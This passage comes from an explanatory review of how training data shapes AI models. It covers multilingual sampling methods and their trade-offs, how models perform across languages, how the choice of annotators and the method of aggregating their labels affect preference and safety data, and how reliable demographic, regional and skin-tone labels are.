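2. Divide the remaining training budget equally among the languages not yet dealt with.
3. If the next language would need more than N repeats to fill its portion, give it exactly N repeats. Otherwise give it the full portion.
4. Subtract that amount from the budget and go on to the next language.

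For example, take three languages with 1, 20 and 1,000 units of text, a budget of 100 units and a limit of four repeats. An equal share would be 33 units each, but the first language reaches its limit at 4, so the other two get 48 each. Sampling with a temperature of 3.33 would instead give them about 9, 21 and 70 units. This would repeat the rarest language more than twice as often and give the largest over three times as much as the second.

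Chung and colleagues compared the methods on models with up to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. On a question-answering test in nine languages, UniMax had the highest average score at all three model sizes, though sometimes by a small margin. In a longer run with the smallest model, it scored 83.1, compared with 82.8 for T = 3.33 and 81.2 for the original shares. English scores differed by only about 1%, even though English made up 47.7% of the training under the original shares and 1% under UniMax. Chung and colleagues think the model learned much of what it needed for English from the other languages.

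### Whether adding languages harms the rest

Other researchers have found that a model does worse in each language as its developers add more languages, an effect they call the curse of multilinguality. A model has a limited number of parameters, so each added language leaves fewer for the rest. But training on one language can also improve a model's performance in another, since related languages share words and grammar and a fact learned in one language may be useful in another.

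Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured both effects in a project with 774 training runs and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They describe a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, with the formula

loss = L + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text per language. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the runs. The positive exponent on K in the second term means that more languages need a larger model. The negative exponent on K in the third term means that each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model can also learn from others.

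According to this formula, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without losing quality needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Training takes about 3.8 times as much computation, only slightly less than training four separate models. These figures assume that every language gets an equal share of the text and has enough text to fill that share, but rare languages seldom do.

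Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always with 40 billion in English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural shares, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 of them. With temperature sampling at 3.3, it rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. Loss on the other languages was also stable under natural shares, but rose by up to 0.1 under temperature sampling.

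The stability under natural shares is less impressive than it sounds, because the added languages were the rarest in the collection and their tiny shares barely changed the mixture. The experiment shows that including 400 languages need not harm the common ones, but it doesn't show that the model serves speakers of all 400 well. It is also hard to explain why, with 25 languages, English benchmark scores were 50% under natural shares and 43% under temperature sampling when the English loss was almost the same. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefited from the larger amounts of German and French under natural shares, but that should have lowered the loss too.

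A second experiment, with 30 languages, supports their argument better. When they kept the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss on other languages started to rise once English made up more than about 40%. When they kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English, even a 60% share for English did no harm. The amount of text in a language therefore seems to matter more than its share.

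Much of the disagreement comes from what each team held constant. Longpre and colleagues divided the training text equally among languages, so every new language took text away from the others. Foroutan and colleagues kept new languages from displacing English text and gave rare languages only a small share of the data. Both teams think a model's limited capacity is part of the problem. In Longpre and colleagues' runs, extra languages did less harm as models grew, and adding parameters helped more than adding text.

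### A team that chose not to upsample

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares several sampling methods tested before the training of Gamayun, a 1.5-billion-parameter model focused on Russian. It reports the results as perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and figures are comparable only within a column.

| Sampling method | English | Russian | Bulgarian | Rarest language tested |
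|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 7.37 | 5.68 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| Temperature 1.43 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| Temperature 3.33 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 5.92 | 3.22 |
| UniMax, up to six repeats | 8.68 | 6.14 | 6.68 | 3.87 |

The team kept the original language shares because it chose to prioritize English and Russian. A sampling temperature of 1.43 lowered perplexity by 8% for the rarest language and 4% for Bulgarian but raised it by 1% for English and 3% for Russian, a trade-off many developers would accept. A temperature of 3.33 lowered perplexity by 17% for the rarest language but raised it by 14% for English.

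Here, UniMax made results much worse for English and no better for the rarest language. This conflicts with Chung and colleagues' results, although the two teams used different kinds of model, text and test. A developer should probably try several methods on a small model before choosing one.

The benefit of adding text in a language also depends on the text's quality, according to the Gamayun team. The team trained small models on the same English text with varying amounts of Russian or Chinese from mC4. Adding Russian steadily improved the models' Russian, but beyond a certain point adding Chinese hardly improved their Chinese. Adding Chinese also harmed their English more than adding Russian did. The team blames poor-quality Chinese pages, though Chinese is also less similar to English than Russian is. Text in rare languages can be worse. According to Chung and colleagues, only 40% of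 the documents labelled as Marathi in one version of mC4 were well-formed Marathi, and half were in other languages. Sampling such a collection more often mostly repeats its errors. Foroutan and colleagues likewise blame noisy text in rare languages for the losses they saw under temperature sampling.

Gamayun's final model was trained first on text that was 37% English, then on better text that was about 70% English. It did as well on English benchmarks as a model trained on over 70% English throughout, and better on multilingual ones. Pouget and colleagues similarly trained on worldwide data before English data. But the Gamayun model also saw more text in other languages overall than the model it was compared with, so the order may not explain all of the improvement. When Foroutan and colleagues introduced English first and the other languages later, the order made no difference to the final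 results in those other languages.

### One model for many languages, or one for each

Developers could avoid competition between languages by adapting a separate model to each. In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) continued training small English models on 12 other languages, either separately or together. For the joint models, they used a version of UniMax with a limit of six repeats. On eight of the 13 languages (the 12 plus English), their models outperformed general multilingual models up to 22 times as large, but they were worse in English. The tests measured grammar and text prediction, so the small models would not necessarily answer questions better.

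Enlarging the joint model improved its handling of whole paragraphs in every language, which fits the idea that capacity is the constraint. For Northern Sámi, joint training was usually better than separate training. Glocker and colleagues had only 75 million tokens of it, compared with 64 billion for Swedish, so a model trained on Northern Sámi alone has little data to learn from. Longpre and colleagues similarly found that, in eight languages, fine-tuning an existing multilingual model was better than training from scratch until the developer had at least 144 billion tokens to train on, which is more text than most languages have online.

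### How models perform across languages in 2026

The best current models are much better than earlier ones at languages with little text online, but they still do worse in them than in English. *M-GATE* (2026) scored translation by successive generations of models on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for low-resource languages, those with little available text, rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The average for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because there was little room for improvement.

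The choice of model matters far more for speakers of low-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models by having them translate text through a series of languages and back. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 out of 100 on high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones, where the next-best model scored 64.4. *HealMed* (2026) gave 14 models medical questions in nine languages. Average accuracy was highest in English. The scores of the middle half of the models spanned 8.5 percentage points in English, 24.9 in Swahili and 44.4 in Zulu. A clinic that chose a model by its English score could therefore get one that performs very poorly in Zulu.

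The pattern is similar for agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. *LoWAgent* (2026) tested web-browsing agents, including some built on GPT-6 and Gemini, in English and four languages with less data. The best Gemini model completed 86.4% of text-based tasks in English. All the commercial models did worse in the other languages, but the scores of open models, which anyone can download and run, fell much more. This larger drop is a particular problem for organisations in poorer countries that cannot afford commercial services.

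It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from language shares, because developers of leading models seldom publish them. One result suggests that scarcity of text is only part of the cause. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same questions about articles in 18 languages. Across 16 languages, scores were on average 0.077 lower than in English, but only 0.016 lower than in Portuguese, which has plenty of text online. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from using any language other than English. Still, the gap tended to be larger for languages with fewer resources (correlation −0.59).

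The choice of languages in a model's training data can also affect products later built on that model. Robot-control models, for example, often build on an existing model that connects pictures with text. *Beyond English* (2026) found that some robot-control models performed little better with instructions in languages other than English than with no instructions, probably because the underlying models had learned from too little text in other languages. A robot maker may have had no part in choosing that text, and would discover the problem only by testing the robot in the languages its users speak.

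## Studies of who does the labelling

After learning from web pages, a chatbot is usually trained further on people's judgements. Annotators choose the better of two answers or rate how safe an answer is, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Moderation systems similarly learn from comments that annotators have marked as offensive or harmless. No test can settle whether a joke is offensive in the way a biopsy can settle whether a mole is malignant, so the label depends on whom the developer asks. The annotators are therefore a sample too, and can miss groups just as a collection of photographs can.

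### How a majority vote removes a minority

Suppose eight annotators from group A and two from group B label every comment by majority vote. Whenever the groups disagree, A wins eight to two, so the finished dataset is the same as if A had labelled it alone. Replacing two of A's members with two more from B would not change any labels, because A would still win six to four.

Most projects have only three to five annotators per item. If a developer draws them at random from a pool that is 20% B, members of B are the majority in about 10% of panels of three and 6% of panels of five. Paying for more annotators per item therefore makes B's view less likely to become the label.

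Groups are seldom unanimous, and majority labels fit many individuals badly. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared each annotator's labels with the majority's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For labels of disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. For labels of positive or negative sentiment, agreement was very low for more than 450 people, around a third of the pool. Some of these annotators may have been careless, and a low score doesn't show that they belonged to any particular group.

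### DICES: a hundred opinions on each conversation

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected enough ratings to compare groups directly. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one set, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the other, 123 Americans all rated the same 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't be due to different material. For this second set, the researchers sought equal numbers of people from each of 12 combinations of age band (three) and ethnic group (four). Annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and anyone who answered "yes" to at least one was counted as judging the conversation unsafe.

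The researchers then removed 19 of the 123 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Those removed were 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women. Someone who sincerely thought every conversation was safe could also have failed the check. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, warns that dropping people who disagree raises agreement scores but may not improve the labels.

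The remaining 104 people labelled conversations safe in just over 60% of their ratings and unsafe in 33%, and they were unsure in 6%. Their majority label differed from that of in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. Choosing between experts and the public can therefore change about a third of the labels, even if the demographic mix of the public raters stays the same.

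*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed ratings of this kind with a statistical model that allows for differences between individual annotators. Younger people were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Ethnicity had a clear effect only in combination with other factors. South Asian women, for example, were more likely than white annotators to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely.

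Findings about such narrow groups need many annotators, and even DICES has few in each. Its 350-conversation set has between 13 and 25 annotators from each ethnic group. With 22 annotators, the estimated share of a group that would call a given conversation unsafe has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Having the same 22 people rate more conversations shows more about their own views, but it doesn't make them more representative of their group.

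### PRISM: people from 75 countries rate 21 models

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) aimed for breadth instead, recruiting 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the online platform Prolific. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity, and 33 smaller national samples covered other regions. Everyone had to use English, and the full sample still leans white, Western and educated.

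Each person was asked to hold six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they live. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models, all from 2023 or earlier.

People from different regions ranked the models differently. One model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven in Africa. Some of this difference is probably noise, because Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings from random samples of 100 people varied widely.

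Their most useful experiment for a developer tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew small panels from the American sample, let each panel pick its favourite model, and checked how highly other people had rated it. Larger panels tended to make better choices. Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by mixed panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people seemed to choose better than mixed panels for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white.

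The most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of Americans when it was among the four on offer.

### Newer collections

Recruiting a wider range of annotators does little good if all the answers they can choose from are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) showed this by comparing the surveyed preferences of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the answers of 21 language models. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and their preferences varied widely within every country. The models' English answers to the same questions leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

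When a model wrote four answers to a question separately, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. An annotator who would prefer such an answer therefore usually has none to choose. Asking the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used this method to build Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% are in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, sex and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement between annotators as well as their average preferences. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a study in which 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models. They were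 recruited from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and location.

### Whether training on these data changes a model

Zhang and colleagues tested their way of generating answers by fine-tuning models to favour particular values. With ordinary sets of answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about half the time, no better than chance. With the more varied sets, they won about 70% to 90% of the time, which shows that varied answers make it possible to teach different values. But the prompts came from PRISM, and a language model both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the test doesn't show that training on Community Alignment's human choices makes a chatbot better for Indians or Brazilians.

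Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PALMs*, did train on those choices, with a separate model for each of the five countries. They scored each model on how well it reproduced the country's cultural norms and its survey answers on personality, values and morality. On average, the models scored 8.59% higher than the best alternative. But the training data also included machine-written explanations of why each person might have preferred an answer, so the gain can't all be attributed to the human choices. The scores also don't measure whether a model gives, say, Brazilians useful answers, which is a different skill from predicting their survey answers.

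*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using a dataset built without new annotators. It turns answers from nationally representative surveys in 20 countries into about 500,000 artificial preference examples. Training models on these examples reduced the error in matching a country's values by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' answers more representative of their national values. This suggests that a good existing survey can partly replace new annotation, at least for broad national values.

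Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether a representative panel is better than a larger, less representative one. They drew 145 of PRISM's annotators using a lottery like those that select citizens' assemblies, with quotas matching American adults on seven attributes. They trained one model on the panel's choices and another on the choices of all 1,394 annotators with usable data. A language model judged which of the two gave better answers according to 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans helped to write. The panel's model, trained on a tenth of the data, won 61.8% of the comparisons.

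Results from a third model weaken this apparently strong support for quotas. Sana and colleagues kept everyone's choices and weighted each person by their chance of selection for the panel. They prove that, on average, this has the same training objective as using a randomly drawn panel. Yet the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. If demographic balance were the main reason for the panel's success, weighting should have produced more of the same gain. The 145 people on the panel may have been a lucky draw. Training also went through their choices about 20 times, compared with twice for the full set, but shortening the training narrowed the panel's lead only slightly, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation. Only 56 of the 145 came from PRISM's American study.

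*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaner test of whether the choice of annotators matters. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related subjects, then fine-tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on white people's ratings scored 4.6 points higher on the same measure than models trained on Black people's.

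These effects are modest but were consistent across the models. Another language model assigned the scores, and its scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to how white and liberal annotators judge it, so the effects do not mean that these annotators are better at the job. Finding out whether a model trained on Black people's ratings serves Black users better would require asking those users.

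### How much a person's group explains

If demographic groups differ in their judgements, knowing an annotator's group should help predict their ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 111,780 judgements of whether online comments were toxic, made by 5,002 Americans. Their basic model had a separate final layer for each annotator, which learned that person's habits from about 22 ratings. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same sex, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people between groups at random.

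The real groups were no more useful than the random ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect, predictions of women's ratings scored 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the random ones. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. None of the differences was statistically significant. The paper's title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

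This experiment gave the model examples of each person's ratings, so adding the person's group may have helped little. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tried predicting ratings by people who were not in the model's training data. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They fine-tuned a language model on the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, sex, race and education, or the text with the annotator's ID number.

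For new texts rated by familiar annotators, the demographic details helped a little and the identification number helped much more. Adding the details to the number brought no real further gain. For unfamiliar annotators, the details hardly helped.

An additional test explains the difference. The details had helped mainly for people with a unique combination, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, because the description was enough to identify them. They made no consistent difference for people who shared a profile with many others. The model had evidently learned about individuals, but little about how their groups tend to judge.

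The result is limited because all the annotators were American and the safety data came from only 104 people, which is very few for learning how four attributes affect someone's view of different texts. Orlikowski and colleagues also point out that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found the opposite, that demographic details improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

Other analyses also find small demographic effects. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined two full datasets of offensive and hateful comments, with 262 and 1,385 annotators. Once they allowed for differences between individuals, no demographic attribute had a clear effect across all comments. Earlier researchers, who had not allowed for these differences, had found such effects in one of the datasets. If each person rates 50 comments, the ratings of a few strict older people can be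 mistaken for hundreds of independent pieces of evidence about age.

Maurer and colleagues did find effects that depend on the text. For example, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. The study's method is designed to shrink small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed some real differences.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examines what explains the variation in labels of sexism in tweets. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of it, while demographic attributes and unexplained differences together accounted for the other 8%. The 92% mostly reflects the fact that some tweets are plainly more sexist than others, so it doesn't show that demographics are unimportant. Disagreement about the same tweet falls within the remaining 8%, and the figures don't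 show how much of that disagreement is demographic.

### Why small effects can still matter

A group difference can be almost useless for predicting individuals and still affect many people. Suppose 30% of group A and 45% of group B find a certain kind of joke offensive, and the groups are the same size. The best guess for any individual is "not offensive" whichever group they belong to, so knowing the group never changes the prediction. The share of the variation that it explains is also tiny:

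0.075² / (0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 2.4%

Here 0.075 is each group's distance from the overall rate of 0.375. Yet a website with a million users from each group would offend 150,000 more people in B than in A. A developer deciding what the website should allow needs to know about that difference, even though it is little help in predicting how any one user will react.

Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) accept part of this argument, writing that group attributes can still serve as base rates. The sexism data may be an example. The odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for white ones. If 20% of white annotators objected to a borderline tweet, that ratio would imply that about 58% of Black annotators did too. But the odds were far lower for annotators from Africa (a ratio of 0.06), so a quota for Black annotators could produce quite different labels depending on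 where the developer recruits them.

The PRISM panels are better evidence for the policy argument, since they show one group's choice leaving another worse off. Demographic quotas therefore seem reasonable for deciding whom to recruit and for checking whether a group's views are missing. The prediction experiments are evidence against treating one recruit as representative of a group. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect. The experiments are also evidence against replacing annotators with a language model told to answer as, say, a 50-year-old Black woman, since Orlikowski and colleagues found that models given such instructions predicted individuals' ratings poorly.

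### Majority labels, group labels and full distributions

After collecting ratings, a developer has to decide how to handle disagreements between raters. For example, on a panel of 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, if 30% of A and 70% of B call a comment offensive, that is 24 + 14 = 38 votes out of 100.

| Method | Resulting label |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Not offensive |
| A label for each group | A: not offensive; B: offensive |
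| Full distribution | 38% offensive |

The majority label is the simplest, and it works well when nearly everyone agrees. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) found this for clear cases of sexism. The majority label fails on comments like this one, where most people in B object but the label doesn't show it.

Separate labels keep B's objection visible, but each group needs enough annotators for reliable results, and the attributes that define the groups must be recorded accurately. The developer must also decide which label to apply when a comment will reach both groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) proposes learning the rules that each group seems to follow and adding the minority groups' distinctive rules to a model of the majority's. Rules in that system can only make content count as more unsafe, so it would help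 if B objects to an insult that A overlooks, but not if A objects to B's ordinary way of speaking. The second case is a real concern because earlier studies, cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, found that white annotators were more likely to label African American English as toxic.

The full distribution of ratings retains the most information and may also make training more effective. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the same toxicity ratings combined in five different ways.

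| How they combined the ratings | Reduction in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 24.2 |
| Averaged the ratings for each answer | 22.9 |
| Took the majority rating | 15.8 |
| Took one person's rating | 14.6 |
| Used only answers with full agreement | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many ratings to learn from, while requiring full agreement left only about 15% of the answers. It is fairer to compare averaging with majority voting, because both produce one label per answer, and averaging still did better by seven points. These differences are larger than any Ali and colleagues found between groups of annotators, so a developer who recruits a diverse panel and then takes a majority vote may lose much of the benefit.

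Another option is to predict each annotator's ratings separately and then combine the predictions. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) takes this approach but warns that it could expose individuals' views on sensitive subjects. A developer could also misuse it by giving less weight to people who often disagree with the majority, which would exclude their views more thoroughly than majority voting does.

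A distribution of labels still depends on who was on the panel. In a panel of 80 people from A and 20 from B, 38% find the comment above offensive, but the figure rises to 50% if the two groups are weighted equally. A website that hides comments when at least 40% of people find them offensive would leave this one up using the first figure and hide it using the second.

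## How reliable demographic and regional labels are

Weighting a panel by group, filling a quota and measuring a gap between groups all require a record of who belongs to which group. So do most methods for making models fairer, but Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) point out in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that these records are largely unavailable in practice. The demographic labels developers do have come from four kinds of source, each of which measures something slightly different.

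| Source | What it records | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How people describe themselves | Some people don't answer, or have a reason to answer differently |
| An observer | How someone else sees them | The answer depends on the observer and the photograph |
| A classifier | What an observer would probably have said | It repeats its observers' errors and adds its own |
| A proxy, such as home district | What is common among people who live nearby | It is wrong for anyone unlike their neighbours |

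Self-report is usually the best source for identity, but Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, describes such data as often incomplete, unreliable and unrepresentative, partly because people have little incentive to answer accurately. Self-reported identity can also be the wrong information to collect. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) distinguish between how a model treats people of a given identity and how it performs on people who look a certain way. For example, a company that wants to know whether women find its product reliable should ask users their gender, but to find out whether a camera fails on dark skin, it needs to know how the skin looks in the picture.

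Classifiers are the cheapest source of labels, but they do badly with small groups. If a minority makes up 10% of a dataset and a classifier assigns 95% of people in each group correctly, it labels 9.5% of the dataset correctly as minority and another 4.5% (a twentieth of the majority) wrongly. Almost a third of the people it labels "minority" therefore belong to the majority. If a speech recogniser were right on 95% of the majority's words and 75% of the minority's, an audit with these labels would measure a gap of about 13 points instead of 20. Classifiers can also leave people out, because most of those that label faces must first detect a face, and detection may fail more often for some skin tones, as Schumann and colleagues note.

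### Racial categories in four face datasets

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether "Black", "white", "Asian" and "South Asian" mean the same thing in different datasets. They used four face datasets: FairFace, LAOFIW, and the RFW and BFW sets that researchers use to test face recognition. They trained a classifier on each dataset to predict its race labels, then tested it on the other three.

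| Training dataset | Accuracy on the same dataset | Average accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |

Khan and Fu then measured how well the four classifiers agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was highest for faces labelled Black (0.78) and Asian (0.73), and lower for South Asian (0.65) and white (0.62). The classifiers disagreed consistently about some people, across many photographs of the same person.

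Too little training data could also cause disagreement, so Khan and Fu divided each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Classifiers from the same dataset mostly agreed with each other more than the four original classifiers did, despite learning from far fewer faces. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets differ in their rules for assigning race. That probably explains part of the disagreement. Differences between the photographs may explain some of it too, because the thirds of one dataset contain the same kind of photograph, while the four datasets came from different places.

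High agreement between classifiers doesn't necessarily mean that their labels are reliable, either. Khan and Fu collected photographs of eight ethnic groups and ran the four classifiers on them. Agreement was 0.96 for Koreans but 0.47 for Filipinos, 0.94 for Icelanders but 0.49 for Sardinians, and 0.89 for Gambians but 0.58 for Ethiopians. They suspect that the datasets agree about who is Black because they all include a narrow range of Black faces. The samples were small, at 27 to 49 faces per group, but the differences are large. A collector could fill a quota for Black faces without including anyone who looks Ethiopian, and a test set with the same narrow range would not reveal the omission.

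### Why categories do not carry across countries

The four categories partly follow the US census, and they have no obvious place for Indigenous Americans, people from the Middle East and North Africa, or people of mixed descent. Labels based on geography can also differ from labels based on appearance. For example, many people in north-east India are South Asian by geography but look more like their neighbours in East Asia than like the faces that datasets label "South Asian".

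The categories in the usual face datasets, when applied to Brazil, have no equivalent for the country's largest group. In the 2022 census, 45.3% of people described themselves as *parda*, 43.5% as white, 10.2% as black, 0.6% as indigenous and 0.4% as yellow, the census term for people of East Asian descent. *Parda* is often translated as "mixed-race", but Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026), in *UFPR-PEs*, keep the Portuguese word because the category concerns appearance and social perception, not ancestry. Two people with the same ancestors can legitimately choose different categories.

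Diano and colleagues built a face recognition test from public videos of 5,103 Brazilian politicians, each labelled with the race or colour they had declared to the electoral authorities. A program had to match 547,519 faces from the videos to a gallery of 70,861 official portraits. It put the right person first for 99.97% of the easy images, 98.97% of the medium ones and 19.1% of the hard ones. Accuracy was close to perfect for every group on the easy and medium images. On the hard images it was highest for white politicians, similar for black and *parda* politicians, and lower for yellow and indigenous ones.

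The difficulty levels come from a face recogniser's own similarity scores, and an image counts as hard if its score against the person's portrait is 0.30 or less. If the recogniser is worse at matching one group's faces, more of that group's images will count as hard, and comparing groups within a difficulty level will hide part of the gap. The results for small groups also look unstable. Indigenous politicians had the highest accuracy in a second test, in which some faces had no match in the gallery.

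Self-declared labels from official records don't rely on annotators' guesses, but they can depend on what people gain by choosing them. Brazil has electoral quotas and public campaign funding connected to race, and Diano and colleagues warn that these may influence which race candidates declare.

### Agreement on skin tone

Skin tone seems easier to define than race, and it may be more relevant to a camera. Dermatologists developed the Fitzpatrick scale, the usual one in medicine, to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, not to describe skin tone. They started with four types and added the two darkest later. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the ten-tone Monk scale to describe how skin looks.

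People find it hard to apply either scale exactly. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), one expert assigned a Monk tone to each of 3,564 people, using several photographs of each where possible. Two others then labelled 1,000 of the same people, 100 from each tone. All three followed a ten-page guide that told them to disregard race and lighting. On average, two annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one step of each other 88% of the time. Random choices would have matched exactly 10% of the time and fallen within one step 28% of the time. Earlier studies of scales with six to eight tones found exact agreement below 40%, so the ten-tone Monk scale does not seem to reduce agreement.

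Matias and colleagues also report a correlation between annotators of 0.94, which they call excellent. The figure is high partly because the sample had equal numbers of people at every tone. When tones vary that widely, even imprecise annotators will rank people in much the same order. The correlation would probably be lower in a collection of mostly medium tones. For a developer, a separate quota for each of the ten tones would therefore be unreliable, but bands of three or four tones should be much more consistent.

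Where annotators live may also affect their labels. Schumann and colleagues asked five professional photographers in India and five in the United States to label pictures of 19 people in good and poor lighting. The two groups differed significantly on three images. In the two images the paper describes in detail, the Indian photographers tended to choose tones 3 to 5 and the American ones 5 to 7. With so many images tested separately, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance. Their larger study, which used trained annotators in five regions, provides better evidence and also found systematic regional differences. They recommend using annotators from several regions and collecting more labels for each image.

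Skin tone labels also depend on which experts assign them. In a pilot, dermatologists tried to judge the skin under people's clothes, as they would when examining a patient, while photographers judged the skin visible in the picture. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that annotators agreed more on pictures of faces than on patches of bare skin, perhaps because a face gives more context. That context could also let a person's apparent race influence the label.

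Measuring the pixels avoids human judgement but not the effects of lighting. The usual measure is an angle,

arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

where L is lightness and b runs from blue to yellow. If a patch of skin has L = 65 and b = 18, the angle is about 40 degrees. Dimmer light that lowers L to 55 cuts it to about 16 degrees, although the person is the same. The formula also ignores how red the skin is. Matias and colleagues write that someone with the darkest Monk tone can look like tone 3 under intense light.

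They trained a skin-tone classifier on whole photographs so that it could account for lighting. Its predictions were within one step of the human label about 90% of the time, averaged with more weight on rarer tones. Earlier studies reported 99% accuracy for some classifiers, but often used photographs of the same people in both the training and test sets, which lets a model recognise the person instead of classifying their skin tone.

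### What broad labels hide

A regional label can be accurate but too broad to be informative. In GeoDE, "the Americas" mostly means Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, so a good score for the region doesn't show how well a model would work in Haiti or Bolivia. Country labels have a similar problem with income, because a collector could meet every national quota with photographs from middle-class city flats. The households in Dollar Street have monthly incomes from $27 to $19,671, adjusted for local prices, and Pouget and colleagues' English-only model recognised about twice as many objects in the richest homes as in the poorest.

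The names of objects can also reflect one culture's idea of them. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, re-examined Dollar Street and found clay pots and cool boxes labelled "refrigerator", a straw mat labelled "bed" and charcoal labelled "stove". They used language models to name the object in each picture, then compared that name with the original label. On average, the two differed for 38.25% of the pictures in a category. Some mismatches may be language model errors or two names for the same thing, so the true figure could be lower.

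Nwatu and colleagues then tried describing objects by their use, for example "an object that provides a place to sleep" instead of "bed". They used CLIP to search for pictures of each of 270 categories, and measured how many of the right ones it found. Descriptions of use narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of six points. But CLIP found fewer of the right pictures overall, partly because it matched some descriptions to the wrong objects. For example, it returned pictures of dishes for a description of objects that clean dishes.

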